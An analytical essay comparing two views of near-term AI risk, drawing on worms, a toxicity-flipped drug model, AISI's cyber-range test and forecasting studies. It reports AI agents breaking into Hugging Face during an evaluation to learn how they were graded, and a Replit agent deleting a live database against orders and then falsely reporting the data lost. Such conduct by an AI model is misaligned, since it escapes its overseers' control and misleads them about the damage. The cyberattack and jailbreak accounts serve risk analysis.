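In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, caution did not keep an unreliable tool out of safety-critical work, because tests had made it look reliable. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the new limits on automated trading that followed a sudden market crash in 2010, but Knight Capital's trading program ran out of control two years later.

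Carlini expects companies to use AI even for work it does badly, because it is cheap and never complains. Landlords already use models to screen tenants, and an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects may never find out why. Carlini doubts any single failure of this kind will cost billions, but thinks a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people is entirely plausible. That is a few dollars each, too little for most people to sue over. So premise 2 holds for small harms that nobody can trace, though it fails for a car crash, where everyone can see who is responsible.

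On the runaway development route, each "step" is an improvement to an AI system. AI already succeeds at many such steps, and a company can recognise success when a test score goes up. Companies are also willing to pay for the expensive computing power that failed experiments use. Premise 5 is the weakest here because a long series of better scores produces a more capable system, but people lose control only if that system also gains power they can't take back.

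Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI and much less from developing it. If so, people would have time to withhold power from a new system after building it. Events in 2026 have made that harder to rely on. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. OpenAI was still testing the agents, and nobody had decided to give them that access. Breaking into one company still falls far short of permanently escaping human control, which would require the agents to keep their access while people tried to remove it.

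## What the record of harm shows

The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya give a baseline for what a fixed, narrow program can do by copying itself. They contained no AI. People wrote every instruction in them, and the programs learned nothing as they spread.

### Two worms that could not learn

The WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May 2017. On each computer it reached, it encrypted the files, demanded a ransom of at least $300 in bitcoin and looked for more computers to infect. It got in through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret for its own spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many owners had not installed it.

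A worm spreads quickly because every victim becomes another attacker. Let s be the number of addresses that one copy tries each second, and v the share of addresses with a vulnerable computer behind them. As long as plenty of vulnerable computers remain, one copy grows in t seconds to about

e^(svt)

copies. Suppose each copy tries 100 addresses a second and one address in 100,000 is vulnerable. One copy then finds a victim every 1,000 seconds, so it would need more than six years to infect 200,000 computers by itself. If every victim joins in, it takes less than three and a half hours. The attacker doesn't have to buy any computing power either, because the victims supply it.

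WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The UK's National Audit Office found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack had disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, and estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The auditors thought basic security practice would have prevented the disruption.

The program was also brittle. On Windows XP, it tended to crash the computer instead of infecting it. Its payment system was so crude that the attackers could not reliably tell which victims had paid, and they collected only about $140,000. Each copy first contacted a meaningless web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address on the first afternoon and registered it for about ten dollars. That stopped most new infections worldwide,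 because every copy made the same check.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, which had hidden the worm in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya used the same Windows flaw, but it also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to enter others where the flaw had been fixed. It demanded a ransom too, but victims could not recover their files.

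In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports a White House estimate that the worm caused $10 billion in damage. It disrupted 17 of the shipping company Maersk's 76 port terminals, and Maersk had to rebuild its network almost from nothing. The company recovered a vital set of account records only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline before the worm could reach it. NotPetya even hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Its inability to tell friend from enemy made it a poor weapon by most standards, but did not reduce the damage to Maersk.

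Experts did the difficult work for both worms but had no say in how others used it. The people at the National Security Agency who built the attack tool did not choose to disable British hospitals, and they could not withdraw the tool once it was public. This is a serious problem for the idea that scarce experts can keep a dangerous technology in check, because refusing to build something comes too late if a copy already exists.

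### Candidate molecules and weapons

Probably the most quoted example of dangerous search by AI comes from a narrow drug-design model. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company. The company's software normally proposes molecules that might work as medicines and penalises those that another model predicts will be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of new technology, the researchers made the software reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that passed the researchers' threshold, including some known chemical warfare agents.

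The software's only relevant abilities were search and speed, and it proposed almost two passing candidates a second. People contributed the model, the data and enough knowledge of chemistry to interpret the output. Nobody made any of the molecules, and the researchers withheld details that would help someone repeat the work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, concludes that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone could redirect such a model, but does not address how toxic those molecules are.

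That reading is right because the checker only predicted toxicity. A search that rewards predicted toxicity finds toxic molecules, but also molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. Without laboratory work, nobody can tell how many of the 40,000 belong to each group. At one candidate a day, making and testing them all would take about 110 years.

Someone who correctly predicted that a molecule was toxic would still have to obtain materials that governments watch, make the substance without dying, and then store and deliver it. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, it had trained chemists, a purpose-built plant and plenty of money, and it used a substance that chemists had known for more than fifty years. Finding a molecule was not one of the cult's difficulties, so 40,000 more candidates would not have solved any of them.

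### The test on a hardened network

Breaking into computers doesn't require a laboratory. The strongest result so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI had deliberately built a weak path into its earlier test networks, but not into this one.

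The network, called Zero Energy, imitated that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it had three separately managed parts, for corporate work, network management and research. It encrypted or signed its internal traffic and ran software to detect attacks on individual machines. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its only goal was to gain administrative control of the research part, and it received no advice on how to do this.

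| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The network had taken five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

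Several conditions favoured the attacker. The network's machines had automatic protection, but the network had no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches released from September onwards.

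Other differences could have made the network either easier or harder to attack than a real company's. It was small and used no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. It also lacked the gullible employees and forgotten old machines that intruders usually look for.

#### Whether the models were still brittle

In the spring, anyone using AI for an attack like this would have needed repeated attempts. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, was weakly defended and took 32 steps to compromise. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first completed it in three runs out of ten, and a newer version did so in six. At the earlier success rate of three in ten, an attacker with ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success, which is how, on the scale view, search makes an unreliable system useful.

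GPT-6.2 Astra did not need this kind of search on Zero Energy, where it won twelve times in a row. A system with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about once in twenty tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's real rate on this network is probably higher. A brittle system can do well on pass@k, which requires at least one success in k attempts, but fails on pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on both.

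Each run still involved a great deal of search. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. The result was reliable because mistakes carried no penalty. A model that tries an idea, learns from the network's response and tries another can be wrong for hours and still finish.

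Security staff could catch a run because of its failed steps. If a run includes 200 failed steps and each has a 1% chance of alerting somebody, 87% of such runs would be noticed before they finished, even if the model would have succeeded in every one when left alone. AISI's test included nobody who could respond, so it doesn't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against people who do.

Many real networks have security staff who fail to respond to intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two exercises in which the US cybersecurity agency sent its own staff to break into organisations that run critical infrastructure. They gained control of accounts across the network at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. AISI's assumption of no defenders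 is accurate for victims like the other organisation.

All twelve runs also used the same network, with the same router mistake, so they tested whether the model could repeat a success and reveal much less about how it would do elsewhere. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports testing the model on 226 challenges built from real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model can succeed every time on one hard network and still fail most of a varied set of hard problems.

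GPT-6.2 Astra is no longer brittle at this task under these conditions, though its ability remains uneven. This is worse for defenders than a brittle system with many copies, because an attacker no longer has to settle for whichever victim a rare success happens to compromise.

The safeguards that AISI switched off are themselves a little brittle. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Here the model is the target of the search, and the target again reacts. OpenAI restricts accounts that look risky, so a user may not get ten attempts.

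Some of a model's weakness also comes from the software around it. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it on task, then closed the gap (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Somebody has to know how to write such a harness, but once it is written, anyone can copy it.

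### Attacks since September 2026

In November 2026, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. That summer, there had been less evidence that tests like these had a counterpart in real attacks. Software makers were releasing repairs at a record rate, but attacks had not risen comparably by 22 September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

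The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes tools that the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which security testers originally built so that organisations could find their own weaknesses. A framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking software. The model plans a few steps, runs the software, reads the result and decides what to do next. Attackers pair these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

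The tools changed the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and it said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), the fullest summary of the agency's findings, reports that an agent can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it within minutes. The agent tries every entry point and password it finds, and uses error messages to improve its next attempt.

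Most of the weaknesses were simple, such as default passwords or login details left in published code. Organisations had tolerated these for years because an attacker was unlikely to spend time looking for them. An agent that can look everywhere at almost no cost removes that protection, even if it isn't good at hacking.

These attacks fit the scale view better than any other case since the worms. The frameworks are narrow, and the agents repeatedly fail and retry. The attacks need no original ideas, and the attacker accepts any vulnerable victim. The NCSC estimated in the same post that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The National Audit Office had reached much the same conclusion about WannaCry nine years earlier, so knowing how to prevent attacks has not reliably led organisations to take the precautions.

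The agents also have a weakness that helps defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the frameworks are noisy, sending a lot of traffic and touching everything they find, so they are easy to detect. The NCSC advises organisations to limit how many requests an account can make and to watch for rapid retries. An agent that could make a thousand attempts a minute would take 200 times as long under a limit of five. But the noise comes from how people built these frameworks, and the agency warns that future ones may be quieter.

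Martin also reports that the FBI has issued a warning about the most widely discussed of the frameworks, saying that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The same framework was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

Some of the autumn's attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold they could use later. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms no longer have the capacity to take everyone who asks for help, though not all firms agree that the industry is struggling. If that shortage of capacity spreads, noisy attacks may go unanswered even when they are easy to detect.

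Real-world attacks appear to be much less advanced than those the models carried out in AISI's test. GPT-6.2 Astra did original research against a hardened network, while the NCSC describes cheap models finding carelessly exposed passwords. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks rather than the attackers' goals. That judgement fits the autumn's attacks, but it would need to be reconsidered if models as capable as Astra became available without safeguards.

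### Influence campaigns

Propaganda is a harder case for the scale view, even though text is about the easiest thing for a language model to produce. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind five covert influence campaigns, two of them Russian. In August it banned more accounts belonging to an Iranian campaign.

One of the Russian campaigns used OpenAI's models to write short political comments for the messaging service Telegram and to fix code for a bot there. The other used them to write comments in several European languages and to translate and edit articles. The Iranian operators had ChatGPT write social media comments and long articles for websites that posed as news outlets. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI found received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI saw no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media.

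Copying is well suited to producing comments for influence campaigns, but it doesn't bring in readers. OpenAI judged in May 2024 that its models had not meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five campaigns. More comments are of little use if hardly anyone responds to the existing ones. The operators also had no quick way to learn which comments had changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it caught, and only what they did with its own product. A campaign that ran an open model on its own machines would have no OpenAI account to ban. The weak response to these comments is therefore good evidence that people won't necessarily read text just because it is easy to generate, but it doesn't show that every such campaign fails. Both reports also date from 2024, and language models have become much more capable since then.

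### The deleted database

Scale played almost no part in the best-known accident with a coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He reported in public posts that the agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

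The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it with the platform's rollback function. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because language models write plausible explanations of their actions whether or not these match what happened inside them.

The agent was brittle. It could write a working application, but it failed to follow a short instruction and then gave its owner bad information about the damage. It wasn't narrow in any way that would have prevented the harm. Nobody ran many copies of it, and it was not searching for a way to delete anything. As at Knight Capital, a software fault led to a loss because the system had permission to act, in this case to change live data.

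A working backup limited the harm, although Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. That protects customers from this accident even if their agents are as unreliable as before. The change required no advance in AI, so Replit could have made it a month earlier.

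Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Capable agents can therefore cause accidents, just as faulty ones can.

### What each view can claim

These cases give little evidence that fragility keeps people safe. It clearly limited the damage only once, when WannaCry's own shutdown check let Hutchins stop it. The noisiness of today's hacking agents is a partial second example, but an attacker can remove it. In the other cases, the limits came from outside the program. Lemkin had a backup, OpenAI closed accounts, and nobody made the 40,000 molecules.

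Narrowness has an even weaker record as a protection. NotPetya could do little except spread and destroy files, yet it caused about $10 billion of damage. The hacking frameworks are also narrow, but the one kind of work they do is breaking into other people's computers. Anyone who calls current AI safe because it is narrow has to explain why narrowness would protect us better in future than it has so far.

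The record for the scale view is also weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. The drug-design model and the Iranian comment writers produced plenty of output with very little effort, but neither led to much harm. The next step required a laboratory in the first case and an audience in the second, and more output supplied neither. The argument from scale works for computer break-ins because attackers learn immediately whether an attempt has succeeded, and success gives them access to something valuable.

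People who hold the brittleness view can also point out that none of these AI cases has a damage estimate close to NotPetya's. That is a fair point about what AI has added so far, but it needs some caution because companies often keep quiet about break-ins and the best intruders go undetected. Some victims may also blame AI for attacks that people would have carried out anyway.

Brittleness no longer explains very well why computer security hasn't had a larger disaster. In November 2026, AISI had a model that could break into a hardened network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. Criminals that autumn were mostly using weaker models against easier targets. The gap between what that model could do and what criminals were doing depends on who can get the stronger models, whether the safeguards hold and whether anyone is watching the network.

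## Which observations would tell the two views apart

Both views can explain AISI's result. Supporters of the brittleness view can attribute GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins to the lack of defenders, and supporters of the scale view can treat them as a preview of what criminals will do with a similar model. Most AI news also fits both views. A model that solves a famous problem looks powerful to supporters of the scale view, but the other side can still consider it narrow because the problem came with a good checker. If the same model then makes a mistake no child would make, supporters of the brittleness view feel vindicated, but the scale view already allowed for such mistakes.

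Economic upheaval also does little to tell the two views apart. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that new technologies normally bring bubbles, lost jobs, a period of poor safety before regulation catches up, and arms races between attack and defence. Someone who considers AI an ordinary technology should therefore expect all of these, as should someone who considers it extraordinary.

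### Weighing an observation

An observation separates two views if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. If E is the observation, then

odds after = odds before × P(E | scale view) / P(E | brittleness view)

where the odds are those of the scale view against the brittleness view. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the observation should change hardly anyone's mind.

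Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and a new model solves a hard benchmark. If the probability of this was 90% under the scale view and 80% under the brittleness view, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and confidence in the scale view rises from 50% to 53%. Ten solved benchmarks would raise it to 76% if the results were independent, but the same few models tend to solve them all, so ten provide little more evidence than one.

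Now suppose AI agents start breaking into companies whose security staff are actively trying to stop them, at a cost of under $1,000 per successful break-in. If the probability of this was 30% under the scale view and 5% under the brittleness view, the likelihood ratio is 6, and confidence in the scale view rises from 50% to 86%. If the period ends without any such break-ins, the ratio is 70/95 and confidence falls from 50% to 42%. Seeing the break-ins would change confidence much more than not seeing them, because they were unlikely under both views.

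These numbers are only useful if people write them down in advance, because afterwards they can easily believe that their own view predicted whatever happened.

The brittleness view claims both that AI's weaknesses will persist and that they keep the danger low. The scale view denies only the second claim, so another study showing that agents are unreliable would support a point both sides already largely accept. The best test is to measure how much harm people can do with a system that is still unreliable or narrow. If AI becomes reliable and general, the weaknesses that the brittleness view relies on will be gone, but the scale view's argument about flawed systems will also be less relevant.

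### Seven observations

Neither side has given probabilities for most of these observations, so the expectations below follow from their arguments and are not stated forecasts.

| Observation | Expected on the brittleness view | Expected on the scale view | Reading in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability relative to accuracy | Reliability lags, and harmful uses stall because of it | Reliability may lag, but harmful uses spread anyway | Accuracy rose steadily in the Princeton study, and reliability only a little |
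| Human hours needed to bring a system to a new task | They stay high, and specialists supply most of them | They fall, or one round of work serves many copies | Poorly measured. Prompts have replaced much of the old tuning, but people still build tools and training environments |
| Gains on tasks without a quick check | Small, which keeps AI out of long, varied work | Possibly small, but many harmful tasks have a quick check | Poorly measured. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful |
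| Whether more attempts solve new problems | Mostly the same problems again | New problems keep falling, or attackers switch targets | Poorly measured for the newest models. Most repeated runs in METR's data all succeeded or all failed |
| Correlation of errors between models | High, so a second model adds little | Low enough for one model to succeed where another fails | Poorly measured for agents. On multiple-choice questions, models often shared wrong answers |
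| Cost per successful attack against active defenders | High, because failed steps give the attacker away | Low and falling | Not measured well. The median was $168 with no active defenders |
| Harm beyond what people with older tools would have done | Little | Substantial and growing | Not measured well. The NCSC found familiar attacks, carried out faster and more cheaply |

Only reliability has a good recent measurement, and that measurement is one of the least useful for settling this dispute because both sides can accept the result. The observations in the last two rows matter most because they test whether AI's weaknesses protect anyone, while most of the others test how weak it is.

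A high correlation between errors supports the brittleness view only when the attacker's models make those errors, because flaws that the victims' models share help the attacker.

### Tests for the poorly measured rows

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues come close to measuring how much human work a new task needs in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Their project, CRUX, gives AI agents real tasks outside any benchmark. In the first task, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them.

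A larger test could use 50 tasks instead of one, drawn at random from ordinary occupations after a model's release so that its developer couldn't prepare for them. Novices and AI specialists would separately try to get the model to a fixed standard on each task, while software logged the hours they spent on prompts, tools and corrections. Chan and colleagues recommend similar time-tracking for AI researchers, as well as trials that compare people and AI on the same research tasks. The most useful result would be the difference in time between novices and specialists. If novices need only slightly longer, specialists can't keep a dangerous use from spreading by refusing to help.

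Tasks that can't be checked quickly are hard to measure for the same reason they are hard to train on. Many older tests have become too easy for models. One remedy, described in Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, is to set unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. This makes the tests harder but still leaves out work that nobody can grade quickly.

Organisers could test such work by collecting 100 research plans, half from AI and half from experienced researchers, and having reviewers rate them without knowing who wrote which. Other teams would then carry out all 100, and a year or two later the organisers could compare the results. The reviewers' ratings would not be enough, because a language model can write a persuasive plan for a bad experiment. The test would be slow and expensive, and the model would be out of date by the end, which is probably why people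 prefer to run tests in mathematics.

Repeated attempts are much easier to test. A developer could give a current model 100 attempts at each of 200 new problems and publish the number of successes on each problem instead of an average. It could then use the same amount of computing for one long attempt at each problem. If the long attempts solve more problems, giving a model time to correct itself helps more than running extra copies. OpenAI's mathematics release suggests this may be true, but it isn't conclusive because most of its results came from a single attempt.

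Testing several developers' models on the same problems could measure how correlated their errors are. Suppose two models each fail on 40 of 100 problems. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about 16 of the same problems, and the second model would solve about 24 of the 40 that the first got wrong. If both fail on the same 35, the second solves only five of those 40. The problems should be of similar difficulty, because mixing easy problems with impossible ones makes any two models' errors look correlated.

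#### Attacks on a defended network

AISI's test needs one major addition, a security team that doesn't know when an attack will come. At $168 a run, defenders who stop 90% of attacks raise the cost per success to $1,680, and those who stop 99% raise it to $16,800. A ransomware gang could afford either. So stopping most attacks does little to deter criminals unless they also lose something hard to replace each time they fail, such as a stolen account or a flaw that the defenders then repair. The test should let the defenders learn from each attack, and it should record what the attackers lose.

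The test should also include skilled people attacking the same networks with ordinary hacking tools. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the damage the AI added. Researchers call the ability that AI adds "uplift", and measure it by comparing what people achieve with and without AI. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recommends more of these studies. It argues that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the most advanced models.

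#### Harm that would not have happened anyway

An uplift study measures what people can do with AI, but harm also depends on whether they choose to do it and what they would have done otherwise. Suppose criminals using AI cause $2 billion of losses in a year, but losses from other attacks fall by $1.5 billion because many of the same criminals have switched to AI. The added harm is $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion a headline would report.

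Insurers are well placed to estimate how much AI adds to attacks. They could compare claims from attacks that AI makes much easier, such as searching for exposed passwords, with claims from attacks it barely affects, such as laptop theft. If the first kind rises faster after a capable model becomes available, the difference is a rough estimate of what AI added. Better defences against one kind of attack would distort the estimate, and it would miss break-ins that companies hide. It would still be better than counting every attack in which someone used AI.

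Expert surveys can't replace these measurements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages record what experts believe and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

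The survey is more useful as a checkable prediction. If each of the 18 risks independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but five years without a catastrophe would still be evidence against the panel's estimates.

### Asking people what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has made the most thorough attempt to find evidence that would separate opposing views about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others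 in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were specialists.

The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This is much more extreme than the near-term harms in the dispute over brittleness. The median forecast started at 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics. After the concerned participants had worked for a median of 31 hours and the sceptics for 80, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

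Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers therefore asked for events that would change people's minds, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each event, and of catastrophe if it happened. Four of the questions are relevant here. For each, dividing one group's median probability of the event by the other's gives a rough likelihood ratio.

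| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI solves at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks use AI, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world | 25% | 1% | 25 |

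The sceptics, who were less worried about AI, thought a solution to one of the mathematical problems twice as likely as the concerned group did. Such a solution would therefore slightly favour the sceptics, but neither group expected it to change its forecast of catastrophe much.

The question about AI copying itself was the best at bringing the groups together, ranking as the most useful for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of one pair whose forecasts of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. When the two results are weighted by how likely the pair thought they were, the expected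 gap is about one point smaller than the original. By the researchers' measure, the question would remove roughly 5% of the disagreement.

To settle this question, an evaluator would have to find all three abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but gaining access to one company's computers demonstrates at most part of that.

#### Why the questions explained so little

Arithmetic partly explains this. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that forecast to 1% later, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%. The sceptics gave low forecasts, so to be consistent they also had to think they were unlikely to see evidence strong enough to alarm them.

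The sceptics were also waiting for real demonstrations, such as AI swinging an election by itself or a developer shutting down an expensive system because it had sought power. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers could solve the problem of making AI behave as intended. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

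A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested another reason, which is that nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened before, so sceptics can point to history while worried people have to explain in several steps why the future will be different. This applies less to near-term misuse, because NotPetya is a precedent for a $10 billion computer attack, and imagining another doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. The question about $10 billion of damage is therefore a better test of the dispute over brittleness than it was of the dispute over extinction.

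The forecasts were also shaky. Most came from about ten minutes' thought. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. In their quick answers, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37%, well above their starting forecast. When the same people spent about an hour on the question, their median was 17%, below their starting forecast, so they had changed their minds about whether the event should raise or lower it. With 11 people in each group, many differences between questions could also be due to chance.

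Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Most of the study's questions will have answers by 2030, which will show whose short-term forecasts were better. It will be harder to decide how much a good record over seven years should count towards a forecast for 2100.

### The common ground of 2025

Two well-known accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* overlaps with the brittleness view but puts more weight on how slowly organisations adopt new tools. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and surpasses people within a few years. Its writers go further than the scale view because they expect AI to stop being brittle. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says their main disagreement with Narayanan and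 Kapoor is that they expect AI to begin improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years.

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Narayanan, Kapoor and three writers of the AI 2027 scenario (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) revised and signed it.

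They agreed that AI might match or beat expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't accidentally send the customer to London, whereas an AI agent might fail to book anything and then report success. Since even people who expect superintelligence think brittleness could last several more years, an AI agent that botches a flight booking in 2028 will not be evidence against their view.

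The signatories disagreed about how much a solved benchmark shows about useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can get superhuman scores on programming tests without being able to replace programmers, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* writers also see a gap between test scores and useful work, but think it is smaller. Measuring how many hours of human work a new task needs would address this directly.

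The statement also predicted that in early 2029, "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". OpenAI's October 2026 release makes that look wrong already, at least for mathematics, since most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A defender could say that mathematics isn't science, or that a system isn't independent if people choose its problems. Both sides signed the prediction, so its failure would not favor either view.

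Another shared prediction is too vague to score. The signatories expected AI to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so", before it could do everything top humans can. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could fit that or contradict it. A number, such as a threefold speed-up lasting a year, would have made the prediction much more useful.

### Revisions after the fact

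The *AI 2027* writers have pushed back their forecasts. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. According to the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median had since moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. The writers attributed the changes to both events and improvements to their forecasting model. These are large changes within a year of publication, though the scenario was always faster than most of its writers expected.

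Narayanan and Kapoor have fewer near-term dates to revise. In a passage quoted in the joint statement, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Readers can at least watch for that, although Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say how much acceleration counts.

Some participants in the forecasting project also revised their views in ways they hadn't predicted. Six of the 11 concerned people lowered their forecasts during the eight weeks, and three of them said the reason was growing attention from governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30%. Yet when the researchers asked about particular policies, concerned participants often expected those policies to make little difference. People's statements about what would change their minds are therefore useful for choosing what to measure, but a poor guide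 to what will persuade them.

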